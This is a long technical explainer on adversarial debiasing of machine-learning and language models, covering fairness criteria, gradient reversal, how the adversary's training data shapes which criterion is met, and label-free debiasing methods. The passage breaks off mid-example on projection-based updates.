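# Adversarial debiasing of language models and the effect of training data on fairness

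## Protected attributes, fairness criteria and the adversary

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its decisions depend less on a protected attribute, which is a property of a person, such as gender or race, that should not affect the decision. Two networks are trained together. One performs the task, such as scoring a CV. The other, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the numbers the first network uses to encode its input, and training then changes that encoding until the adversary predicts poorly. Researchers have applied the method to census records, tweets, online biographies and CVs, with mixed results. Much of the variation comes from the data, including which examples the adversary is trained on, how evenly men and women are distributed across the labels and, for language models, what text the model was pretrained on.

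### From text to prediction

A text classifier has an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called its representation, and a prediction layer, which turns that list into a label. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write this as c(h(x)), where x is the text, h the encoder and c the prediction layer. Their encoder was a small recurrent network that processed a tweet word by word and passed its final state to the prediction layer.

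Newer systems often start from a large pretrained model. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compares nine pretrained text encoders, including BERT and two OpenAI models. Each turns an applicant's biography into a vector. Further layers combine the vector with structured facts such as education and experience, and output a suitability score between 0 and 1. The vectors are computed before training begins, so the adversary in this design can change only the layers on top.

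The split into two parts matters because the prediction layer c receives only the representation h(x). If h(x) carries no information about gender, then c(h(x)) cannot vary with gender, whatever c computes.

### Why deleting the attribute fails

Deleting the protected attribute from the input does not reliably remove the information it carries, because other features usually encode it too. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

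Each of those features may be a poor clue by itself. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. But a browsing history holds many such clues, which can be combined. In an idealised case, the features are independent and normally distributed, and the average of each differs between men and women by a fifth of a standard deviation. With equal numbers of men and women, the best possible classifier then guesses gender correctly 54% of the time from one feature, 84% from 100 features and 98% from 400.

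Text is full of such proxies, features that stand in for the attribute. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr". They then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations so that occupation could not help predict gender. A classifier that used only which words occurred reached 65.5% accuracy and a recurrent network reached 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The words the network weighted most included "women", "husband" and "mother". The classifier that predicted *occupation* also put more weight on "women" after the pronouns were removed. Deletion shrank the gaps between men and women at roughly the same accuracy, but part of the model's reliance on gender had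 moved to other words.

Amazon had the same problem with a CV-scoring tool, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers neutralised that term and others but could not guarantee that the tool would not use other proxies, and the company eventually disbanded the team.

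Recent language models can infer gender and ethnicity very well from indirect cues in a CV. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight combinations of ethnicity and gender. They scored the models' predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Across the models tested, F1 ranged from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender and from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity. The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages listed, but inferred gender from several weaker cues combined. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 for gender was 0.474 with languages alone, and rose to 0.774 when activities were added, 0.861 with volunteering as well, and 0.980 with hobbies. The researchers chose markers that were recognisable stereotypes, so these scores probably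 overstate how well models can infer gender and ethnicity from an ordinary CV.

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German CVs from 30 real applicant profiles, pairing each profile with the same 40 names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple word-based classifier still predicted the gender of the original name with 82.5% accuracy for CVs written by ChatGPT and 87.7% for those by Gemini. The main clue was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often under women's names. Since the qualifications were identical, the difference came from the models. Accuracy in predicting ethnicity was close to chance. Leininger and colleagues note that a recoverable attribute is a precondition for discrimination but does not prove that it occurs.

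### Three fairness criteria

Whether a decision is fair depends on what one compares. Here, A is the protected attribute, Y is the true label (1 for the positive class, such as "qualified") and Ŷ is the prediction. Hardt and colleagues set out three criteria.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the positive prediction at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman)

Equal opportunity compares only people who truly belong to the positive class:

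P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman)

Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who do not belong to it:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = woman), for y = 0 and y = 1

The probability of a positive prediction is the true positive rate when y = 1 and the false positive rate when y = 0. If 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are qualified, the groups' base rates are 40% and 20%. A perfect classifier accepts exactly the qualified applicants.

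| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified (base rate) | 40 (40%) | 20 (20%) |
| Accepted by a perfect classifier | 40 | 20 |
| Rate of positive predictions | 40% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 40/40 = 100% | 20/20 = 100% |
| False positive rate | 0/60 = 0% | 0/80 = 0% |

The perfect classifier meets equal opportunity and equalised odds but fails demographic parity by 20 percentage points. No classifier that satisfies parity on these applicants can be more than 90% accurate. If it accepts 30 from each group, it rejects at least 10 qualified men and accepts at least 10 unqualified women, making at least 20 errors among the 200 applicants. Accepting any other equal number between 20 and 40 from each group gives the same minimum, and numbers outside that range give more errors.

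Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for this and for a second defect, which they take from earlier work. Parity permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other. If a model accepts the 30 best men and 30 women at random, parity holds, though on average only 6 of those 30 women are qualified. This can happen without ill intent when the model had little training data on women.

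The case for demographic parity is that the recorded label Y may be wrong. Suppose that 40 of the women were qualified and past assessors wrongly failed half of them. A classifier that reproduces the assessors' labels has a true positive rate of 100% for both groups when measured against those labels, but it passes only half of the qualified women. Equal opportunity and equalised odds both treat the recorded label as the truth. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, so label errors don't affect it, and the classifier in this example would violate it. The choice between the criteria therefore depends largely on how much one trusts the labels.

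None of the three fairness criteria is very useful without an accuracy figure, because a classifier that rejects all 200 applicants satisfies all three.

Experiments on text mostly report how far a model falls short of equal opportunity, usually as the true positive rate gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues define this gap for each occupation as the true positive rate for one gender minus the rate for the other. Their word-based classifier, with names and pronouns left in, correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on it would have worsened the existing imbalance.

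With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, which researchers have to combine into one number. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) shows that papers do this in many ways, which makes their results hard to compare. A plain average of gaps of 2 and 20 points is 11. The root mean square (square the gaps, average them, take the root) is 14.2, because squaring gives the worse occupation more weight. The choice of summary can therefore change which of two models looks fairer.

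### The adversarial game

Adversarial debiasing came from domain adaptation, the problem of making a model trained on one kind of data work on another. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained an image classifier's features until a second classifier could no longer predict which of two image collections a picture came from. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, had the second classifier predict a sensitive variable, such as gender, instead of the image collection.

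Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes the representation h(x).
2. The prediction layer computes Ŷ from h(x). The task loss, L_task, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake costs a lot.
3. The adversary computes a guess at A from the same h(x), and its loss, L_adv, works the same way.
4. The prediction layer's weights move so as to lower L_task, and the adversary's weights so as to lower L_adv.
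5. The encoder's weights move so as to lower L_task − λL_adv. They thus *raise* the adversary's loss, and the number λ sets how much this counts against the task.

In symbols, with θ for the weights of each part and μ for the size of the step:

θ_task ← θ_task − μ · ∂L_task/∂θ_task

θ_adv ← θ_adv − μ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_adv

θ_enc ← θ_enc − μ · (∂L_task/∂θ_enc − λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_enc)

Standard training software minimises a single loss and is not set up to handle that minus sign. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by adding a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. In the forward pass, the layer passes h(x) on unchanged. In the backward pass, when the software calculates how each weight affected the loss, the layer multiplies the gradient going from the adversary to the encoder by −λ. The software can then minimise L_task + L_adv as usual.

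A model with three weights is enough to show the conflict. A qualified woman (Y = 1, and A = 1 for women) has the single input x = 1. The encoder multiplies it by w = 0.5, so her representation is 0.5. The prediction layer multiplies that by c = 1 and the adversary by a = 2, and each turns its result into a probability with the logistic function. The prediction layer gives "qualified" a probability of 0.622, and the adversary gives "woman" 0.731. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, one step looks like this:

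| Weight | Gradient of L_task | Gradient of L_adv | Signal used | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction layer, c | −0.189 | none | −0.189 | 1.000 | 1.094 |
| Adversary, a | none | −0.134 | −0.134 | 2.000 | 2.067 |
| Encoder, w | −0.378 | −0.538 | −0.378 + 0.538 = 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.420 |

The adversary's new weight alone would raise its probability for "woman" from 0.731 to 0.738, while the encoder's new weight alone would lower it to 0.698. Together they lower it to 0.704, so the adversary's prediction is worse after the step. The task prediction also gets worse, with the probability of "qualified" falling from 0.622 to 0.613. Without an adversary, w would have risen to 0.689. An unqualified man with x = −1 would change w in the same way, so his representation and hers move towards each other.

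The outcome depends on λ. At λ = 0.5, the task loss has a stronger effect on w than the adversary does, and w rises to 0.554. Above about 0.7, the adversary's effect is stronger and w falls. If w fell to zero, everyone would have the same representation, and both the adversary and the prediction layer could only guess. Edwards and Storkey note this trivial solution, which the task loss is meant to prevent.

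They also report that training is sensitive to the adversary's strength. The encoder gets weak gradients when the adversary is too good and uninformative ones when it is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy passed, say, 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. They do not prove that training converges.

An adversary's failure to predict the protected attribute can make decisions fairer because any classifier that reads the representation could itself serve as an adversary. If even the best adversary cannot separate men from women, no decision rule of the same type can accept the two groups at very different rates. Edwards and Storkey express this as a formal bound on the parity gap. The bound applies to the best possible adversary, but training produces one particular network, which may be weaker.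 Elazar and Goldberg found that even when the adversary had been reduced to guessing, a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations, called an attacker, could still predict the attribute better than chance.

### Four bodies of data and the ways they are skewed

At least four separate datasets affect how fair such a model is, and the earliest is the *pretraining corpus*. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) describes how word vectors learned from Google News placed "doctor" nearer to "man" than to "woman". Cleaning the data used in later training does not necessarily undo such associations. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network on biographies without pronouns, then tested it on biographies with them. The network gave heavy attention to "she", a word absent from its own training data, which they attributed to the pretrained word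 vectors.

The model learns its task from the texts and labels in the *task's training data*. The *adversary's data* also need labels for the protected attribute, which are often private or expensive to collect, so this dataset may be much smaller. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained the adversary on a separate dataset and found that the mix of task labels in it determines which fairness criterion the model moves towards.

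The makeup of the *test data* affects whether a classifier passes a fairness criterion. The perfect classifier from the table failed demographic parity, but it passes when tested on 20 qualified and 20 unqualified people of each gender, because it accepts half of each group. Small test groups also make the results less precise. With 20 qualified women in the test set, accepting one more or one fewer changes the true positive rate by 5 percentage points. Han and colleagues recommend that papers report the number of test examples for each combination of label and group, so readers can check for both problems.

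Any of these collections can contain more examples from one group than another. In a set with 90 men for every 10 women, an extra 5 points of error among the women adds only half a point to the overall error rate, so training a model to minimise average error does little to correct it. Chouldechova and Roth describe this as fitting the majority. When one rule cannot suit both populations, training produces the rule that suits the larger one. Labels can be unevenly distributed too. If few examples have the positive label, a model that never predicts it will still have high accuracy.

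Label-group skew is harder to spot because the totals can look balanced. Elazar and Goldberg built sets of tweets in which half were by men and half were positive, but men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women 80% of the negative ones. They compare this to a set of CVs in which women are scarce among the managers and common among everyone else. A model trained on such data can use gender as a shortcut to the label. The skew also distorts measurement, since an attacker tested on the same data could predict gender with 80% accuracy from sentiment alone. They therefore trained and tested their attackers on balanced data. Some papers call this skew stereotyping. It may reflect the world accurately, because two groups with different base rates, like the applicants in the table, always produce it.

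Labels can also be wrong in a way that favours one group. Chouldechova and Roth give the example of predicting crime, where the records show who was arrested, not who committed an offence, and police arrest more people where they patrol more. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys reproduce the problem by training on suitability scores with a deliberate gender bias, because employers seldom have unbiased scores. They keep a set of unbiased scores for part of the evaluation, which is possible only because their CVs are synthetic. In real data, counting labels by group will reveal every other kind of skew described here, but if 20 women are labelled qualified, the count cannot show whether another 20 were qualified and wrongly marked down. Chouldechova and Roth observe that correcting biased labels generally requires knowing or assuming how the bias got in.

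## Census income: the adversary's data decides which criterion is met

In 2017 Beutel and colleagues tested how the choice of examples for the adversary affects the resulting fairness. They used census records, not text, and a network with a single hidden layer, so their numbers don't carry over to language models. But the small setup let them change only the adversary's data, and researchers later used the same arrangement on text.

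Their motive was the scarcity of attribute labels, particularly for small groups. If 5% of users belong to a group, a company has to label about 20,000 randomly chosen users to find 1,000 members. The adversary's training set is therefore usually small, and someone has to choose which users to include.

### Two heads and two streams of data

The records come from the Adult dataset, an extract of the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and gender is the protected attribute.

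| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or less | 15,128 | 9,592 |
| Above $50,000 | 6,662 | 1,179 |
| Share above $50,000 | 30.6% | 10.9% |

Men make up 67% of the records and 85% of the people earning more than $50,000. The paper reports that 16.5% of women earn above that threshold, but its own counts (1,179 of 10,771) give 10.9%.

The network turns each record into a representation of 128 numbers. Two output layers, called heads, take this representation as input. One head predicts income, and the other, the adversary, predicts gender, with gradient reversal between it and the representation. Each head has its own stream of examples in batches of 32, so the income head can train on all the training records while the adversary trains on a small set with gender labels. In 100,000 training steps, the adversary draws 3.2 million examples. Its set usually contains 2,000 people, so it trains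 on each person about 1,600 times.

Beutel and colleagues varied three properties of the adversary's set:

- **Gender:** equal numbers of men and women, or the same mix as the training data.
- **Income:** only low earners, only high earners, or equal numbers of both.
- **Size:** 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 people.

They ran each training procedure ten times, averaged the results and tested on 8,140 people.

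Without an adversary, the network was 82.33% accurate. Its parity gap was 0.1911, meaning that it predicted a high income for men 19.1 percentage points more often than for women. The equality gaps compare the network's accuracy for men and women with the same true income, and were 0.1076 for low earners and 0.0589 for high earners. A perfect classifier would have equality gaps of zero but a parity gap of 0.196, because the true rates of high income differ by that much between men and women. The network's parity gap is therefore about as large as the one in the data, while its equality gaps come from its mistakes.

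### One label and equal opportunity

Suppose the adversary sees only high earners, half of them men. Let p_m be the share of high-earning men for whom the income head correctly predicts a high income, and p_w the same share for women. One possible adversary simply copies the income head. It guesses "man" when the income head predicts a high income and "woman" otherwise. It is then right about p_m of the men and 1 − p_w of the women, so its accuracy is

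½ · p_m + ½ · (1 − p_w) = ½ + ½ · (p_m − p_w)

The best adversary is at least this accurate. If training changes the representation until even the best adversary is right only 53% of the time, p_m − p_w can be at most 6 percentage points, and at 50% it can't be above zero. The same argument works with the guesses swapped if women have the higher rate, so at 50% the two true positive rates must be equal, as equal opportunity requires.

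Because this adversary is never trained on low earners, the representation can still encode their gender. An adversary trained only on low earners has the opposite effect and brings the false positive rates closer together.

Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with a filter for dangerous content that should not depend on a post's topic. If the adversary is trained only on harmless posts, the filter can still learn to treat slurs specific to one topic as signs of danger. Training the adversary on dangerous posts too would discourage this, because the slurs reveal the topic.

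*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proves bounds of this kind for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, though for equalised odds the adversary must also receive the true label. Like Edwards and Storkey's bound, these bounds hold only for the best possible adversary.

### Both labels and demographic parity

Beutel and colleagues also argue that an adversary trained on both high and low earners pushes the model towards demographic parity, because it removes gender from the representation altogether. This holds when the men and the women in the adversary's data each have the same mix of incomes as in the population. It may not hold when the data has equal numbers of high and low earners.

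The following calculation is an illustration and not a result from the paper. Suppose the adversary's set has equal numbers of people in all four combinations of gender and income. Suppose also that the trained model has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both genders. These are realistic values, since the baseline's accuracy implies overall rates of about 0.63 and 0.12. A group with base rate b then receives positive predictions at the rate

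0.6 · b + 0.1 · (1 − b)

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate in the adversary's set | 50% | 50% |
| Positive predictions in the adversary's set | 35% | 35% |
| Base rate in the census records | 30.6% | 10.9% |
| Positive predictions in the census records | 25.3% | 15.5% |

In the adversary's set the two rates match, so the predictions don't help an adversary guess gender. In the census records there is still a parity gap of 9.8 points. Using the paper's figure of 16.5% for women, their rate would be 18.3% and the gap about 7 points. In general, when both groups have the same error rates, the parity gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are unrelated to income.

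The balanced set doesn't guarantee equalised odds either. If the adversary can only guess, positive predictions must be equally common for both genders in the set as a whole. True and false positive rates of 0.7 and 0.1 for men and 0.6 and 0.2 for women would satisfy that, because both pairs average 0.4, but equalised odds requires each rate to be the same for both genders.

A researcher who wants parity in the population can use equal numbers of men and women, each drawn at random from everyone of that gender. This changes how many people of each gender are in the adversary's data, but not the distribution of income within each gender. Balancing income as well changes what the adversary measures.

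### What happened in the experiments

The results for single labels followed the theory. The equality gap for each income group, high or low earners, shrank most when the adversary was trained on that group alone. An adversary trained on both groups reduced all three gaps, including the parity gap. This is compatible with the calculation above because a gap can shrink without closing. Beutel and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract on Google's research site than in the full paper, and write there that theory and results still differ.

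With equal numbers of men and women, the adversary reduced every gap much more than with the unbalanced mix, and the ten runs of each procedure gave much more similar results. Accuracy also fell further, so some of the advantage may just be that balanced data makes the adversary stronger, which a larger λ could also do to some extent. It's less obvious that a larger λ would make the runs more consistent.

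An example from Madras and colleagues shows how an unbalanced set can mislead an adversary. Suppose 95% of people belong to group 0 and 5% to group 1, and the representation is a single bit. The bit is 1 for 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so a classifier that accepts everyone with a 1 has a parity gap of 37 points. But group 0 is large enough to make up 60% of the people with a 1. An adversary trained with the usual logarithmic loss will therefore guess group 0 for everybody, and its guesses won't reveal the gap. The encoder still receives some signal, because the probability the adversary gives to group 1 rises from 3% when the bit is 0 to 40% when it is 1.

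Madras and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the adversary's error within each group before adding the averages together, so each group counts equally whatever its size. They tested this on the Adult data too. When the remaining gaps between groups were small, their objective gave better accuracy than the logarithmic loss, and the objective designed for each fairness criterion usually worked best for it. The results were less consistent when the gaps were larger, which they attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

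The most encouraging result was that gender labels for 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, were in most cases enough to have a marked effect on the fairness measures. Small sets had a strong effect even when they contained only low earners, which was one of the less favourable settings. But the task involved only two genders and a small network, and it was an open question whether so few labels would be enough for text.

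### A one-label adversary in a Google product

Google later tried the one-label adversary on a real product. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy, so that the company can act against it. False positives harm users who have done nothing wrong, so the adversary was trained only on items that complied with the policy. It also had few examples because few users had shared their demographic details.

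When the team sampled items by how much people used them, the original linear model wrongly flagged one group's items 5.3 times as often as other people's. Part of this difference arose because the group had more borderline items that human raters were also unsure about. When the team compared models, the ratio was 2.62 for the linear model, 1.44 for a network with one hidden layer and 1.04 for the same network with an adversary. Switching from the linear model to the better network accounted for most of the reduction, and adding the adversary nearly closed the remaining gap.

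The team found adversarial training too unstable to maintain easily. They replaced the adversary with a penalty on the correlation between the model's prediction and group membership, again measured only on items that complied with the policy. With the penalty, the ratio was 1.05 and training was more reliable.

Reducing the gap for one group did little for another. A penalty for the first group moved the second group's ratio only from 1.37 to 1.31, while penalties for both groups brought it to 1.11. But the second group's own false positive rate did not fall. Its ratio improved because the model produced more false positives for everyone else.

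### Borrowing attribute labels for text

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, brought the separate stream of adversary data to text. Their encoder and prediction layer minimise

Σ L_task (over the task data) − λ · Σ L_adv (over the adversary's data)

while the adversary minimises its own loss, L_adv. The two collections can overlap or have no texts in common. The task data need no attribute labels, and the adversary's data need no task labels.

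Their first test used 100,000 tweets, each with a positive or negative sentiment label and a "race" label, which recorded whether the tweet resembled African American English or Standard American English. They skewed the sentiment labels by group in the training data, so that positive tweets in African American English and negative tweets in Standard American English each made up 40%, and the other two combinations 10% each. The test data were balanced. A frozen encoder, pretrained on more than a billion tweets to predict emojis, supplied the input for three trainable layers.

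Han and colleagues then hid the race label on most of the training tweets. With labels on 10,000 tweets (10%), the trade-off between accuracy and the true positive rate gap was hard to tell apart from that with all 100,000 labels. With 1,000 labels, the adversary still reduced the gap, but accuracy fell more for the same reduction.

A second test, on hate speech, used a recurrent network and about 31,000 training tweets, with the author's age as the protected attribute. Training with only 0.1% of the age labels, about 31 tweets, gave a trade-off close to that with all of them. But the experiment used many more age labels than that, because good values of λ were chosen by measuring the true positive rate gap on a development set of about 6,700 tweets that also had age labels.

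Han and colleagues trained the adversary for the sentiment task on race labels from the hate-speech tweets. Those labels divided authors into "white" and "other", a slightly different distinction from the one in the sentiment data. Some models roughly halved the gap with little loss of accuracy, but the overall trade-off was worse than with 1,000 labels from the sentiment data. The trade-off was still much better than that from replacing the model's predictions with random ones until the gap shrank.

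The researchers also tried the method on part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, verb and so on. They trained the tagger on web text without age labels and the adversary on online reviews with age labels. The accuracy gap between older and younger reviewers was initially 1.74 points. In the fairest models, it fell to 1.70 when the researchers chose the adversary's reviews at random, and to 1.57 when they chose reviews from which a classifier could not predict age. The test set had only 600 sentences, so differences of this size are weak evidence.

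### Training without attribute labels

Other researchers have tried to do without any attribute labels. They need a proxy for the attribute in the data, and their choice of proxy determines what the model removes.

The simplest substitute is a description of each group. DAFair, the method in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2024), uses pairs of short, nearly identical sentences that mention different groups, such as one about a man who excelled in his field and one about a woman who did. ChatGPT wrote ten pairs for each task, and training used four at a time. The encoder turns these sentences into vectors in the same way as the training texts. For each text, the method measures the similarity to both sentences in a pair, converts the two similarities into probabilities that add up to 100%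 (similarities of 2 and 1 become 73% and 27%), and penalises the model if the probabilities are not equal. The method doesn't train an adversary, but someone still has to name the attribute and the groups.

They tested DAFair on predicting occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies, with gender as the attribute, and on predicting the sentiment of tweets, with the two varieties of English as a proxy for race. With BERT, the gap in true positive rates fell from 14.7 to 12.3 points for occupations and from 25.3 to 21.7 for sentiment. Accuracy fell by one to two points.

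Iskander and colleagues also measured how many labels other methods need to outperform DAFair. Without labels, DAFair beat three methods that remove attribute information from a trained model when those methods had up to 100 labels for sentiment or 1,000 for occupations. The methods that used labels did better with 1,000 labels for sentiment and 100,000 for occupations. So whether a few hundred labels are worth having can depend on the task.

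Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, add a classifier that does not require naming the attribute. This classifier, called a success detector, uses the representation to predict whether the main model will get the answer right, without being given the correct task label. They reason that if it can still predict success or failure confidently, the text probably contains a simple cue that the main model uses as a shortcut. Training then reduces that text's weight to (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the outcome that occurred and γ sets the strength of the reduction. With γ = 2, a text with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25.

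Orgad and Belinkov also built a version with labels, in which the detector predicts race or gender and training gives less weight to texts that reveal it. The rest of the method is the same, which makes the two versions useful to compare. On sentiment with BERT, the version without labels reduced the gap from 26.7 to 24.0 points, while the version with labels reduced it to 12.4 at almost the same accuracy. On occupations, the version without labels did not reduce BERT's gap, though it improved other fairness measures.

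MABR, short for multilayer adversarial bias removal, combines the success detector with an adversary. Yin, Wang and Ling (2025), in *MABR*, put a detector on every layer of the encoder, on the theory that early layers contain associations with single words and later ones subtler stereotypes. Training has two phases:

1. For one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, the main model learns the task and the detectors learn to predict its successes.
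2. In later epochs, the method flags a text if a detector's score is above a threshold or if the main model gets the text wrong. At each layer, an adversary tries to tell flagged texts from the others, and gradient reversal changes the encoder to make this harder.

The adversary here predicts a label that the system itself produces, and this label can change during training. No part of the system receives race or gender.

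The table shows the results for these methods with BERT. Accuracy is in per cent and the true positive rate gap is in percentage points. Arrows show the change from ordinary to debiased training. Each paper trained its own baseline, so the change within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

| Method | Attribute labels in training | Occupation accuracy | Occupation gap | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment gap |
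|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIND | no | 86.4 → 82.6 | 13.6 → 13.7 | 77.9 → 76.1 | 26.7 → 24.0 |
| BLIND's version with labels | yes | 86.4 → 83.4 | 13.6 → 12.2 | 77.9 → 76.2 | 26.7 → 12.4 |
| DAFair | no | 83.4 → 82.3 | 14.7 → 12.3 | 79.2 → 77.2 | 25.3 → 21.7 |
| MABR | no | 86.9 → 85.7 | 13.5 → 10.1 | 77.1 → 76.6 | 24.3 → 13.7 |

MABR has the best figures of the methods without labels, and using every layer seems to help. When Yin and colleagues removed the multilayer detection, the occupation gap rose from 10.1 to 12.8 points and the sentiment gap from 13.7 to 14.5.

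They conclude that MABR often surpasses methods that use demographic labels, but they compared it with only two methods that had those labels during training, INLP and RLACE. Both are linear projection methods, which delete the directions of a representation from which a linear classifier can predict the attribute. The comparison did not include an ordinary adversary trained on race or gender labels, or the version of BLIND that uses labels, so it remains unclear how much MABR loses by not using labels.

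The evidence for how MABR works is also weaker than the results. Yin and colleagues report that on the sentiment task with BERT, the detectors were more than 79% accurate before adversarial training and more than 76% afterwards. They take this to mean that many texts contain shortcuts. But the main model was right about 77% of the time on the test data, so a detector that always predicted that the main model was right would have scored about the same.

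A more basic problem with treating easy texts as biased is that a text can be easy to classify for legitimate reasons. The word "surgery" makes a surgeon's biography easy to classify, and using it isn't unfair. Both BLIND and MABR are based on the assumption that simple cues in language are generally spurious, which seems too strong for a task like this. This assumption might partly explain why BLIND lost almost four points of accuracy on occupations.

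*Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (Masoudian, Frohman and colleagues, 2024) uses the task labels instead. The method averages the representations in each class, such as all nurses, and penalises the distance between each text's representation and its class average. If every nurse had the same representation, nobody could use it to tell male nurses from female ones. An attacker could still guess from the occupation alone that a nurse is probably a woman.

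They measured leakage, or how well attackers could predict the attribute from the finished representations. Leakage is scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each group, so guessing between two groups gives 50%. On the biographies, BERT's gender leakage fell from 67.0% to 59.2%, compared with 61.9% for an adversary that had gender labels. On a set of hate-speech tweets, its race leakage fell from 93.3% to 66.7%, compared with 75.6% for the adversary. Accuracy on occupations fell by only 0.3 points, and accuracy on hate speech rose by 1.7.

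Surprisingly, a method without labels hid the attributes better than one with them. The adversary may have been at a disadvantage, since Masoudian and colleagues fixed its λ at 1 instead of tuning it for each dataset. They also didn't report true positive rate gaps, so their results show that the representations reveal less about gender and race, but not that the decisions are fairer.

The newest of these methods, H-SAL, uses what people write about themselves. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected answers from four Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, along with the "About Me" texts of the people who wrote them. The task was to predict whether readers would find an answer helpful. H-SAL is a linear projection and has no adversary. It deletes the directions in the answers' representations that vary most closely with the representations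 of the profiles. One deletion can cover several attributes, because a profile may hint at the writer's country, gender and standing on the site.

Shao and colleagues found that this often matched or outperformed the same kind of deletion with explicit labels. It depends on the profiles containing clues to the attribute being removed, such as gender. Shao and colleagues also derive a bound on the correlation between the answers and the attribute. In the most favourable case, if the profiles have a correlation of 0.9 with both the answers and the attribute along the best direction, the answers and the attribute must have a correlation of at least 0.62. If both correlations are only 0.7, the bound falls to zero and no longer guarantees any correlation.

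Without attribute labels, it is also hard to decide how strongly to debias a model, because the gap can't be measured during training. DAFair, BLIND and MABR handle this by debiasing as strongly as they can while keeping a set share of the original accuracy, between 95% and 98%. The researchers could check that this worked only because their test data had attribute labels. A company without any could train a model the same way but would not know whether the gap had shrunk, so Iskander and colleagues strongly recommend collecting a small validation set to find out.

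## Word analogies and income: choosing the criterion by what the adversary sees

Beutel and colleagues chose a fairness criterion by selecting the adversary's training examples, whereas Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, did so mainly by changing the adversary's inputs. Their adversary receives the model's output, such as a 62% probability that a person earns more than $50,000, rather than the hidden representation. It pushes the model towards demographic parity if the output is its only input, and towards equalised odds if it also receives the true label. For equal opportunity, they restrict the adversary's examples to one label, as in the census experiment.

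The true label makes this difference because it already carries some information about gender. A high earner in the census data is probably a man, whatever the model predicts. The model can only remove the information about gender that its prediction adds to the label. Once the prediction adds none, men and women with the same label receive the same distribution of predictions, which is equalised odds.

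### The three terms of the update

The adversary's weights move so as to lower its own loss, as before. The model's weights W follow a new rule:

W ← W − μ · (g_task − proj − α · g_adv)

Here g_task is the gradient of the task loss and g_adv the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to W. The middle term, proj, is the part of g_task that lies along g_adv:

proj = (g_task · g_adv) / (g_adv · g_adv) × g_adv

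The first term lowers the task loss and the third raises the adversary's loss, with α in place of the earlier λ. Without the projection, the first term can outweigh the third, as it did in the earlier three-weight example at λ = 0.5, where the encoder's weight rose and made gender easier to predict.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_task = (2, 1), g_adv = (1, 0), α = 0.25 and μ = 0.1. For small steps, the losses change roughly as follows:

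| | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Combined gradient | (1.75, 1) | (−0.25, 1) |
| Change in the weights | (−0.175, −0.1) | (0.025, −0.1) |
| Change in the task loss | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Change in the adversary's loss | −0.175 | +0.025 |

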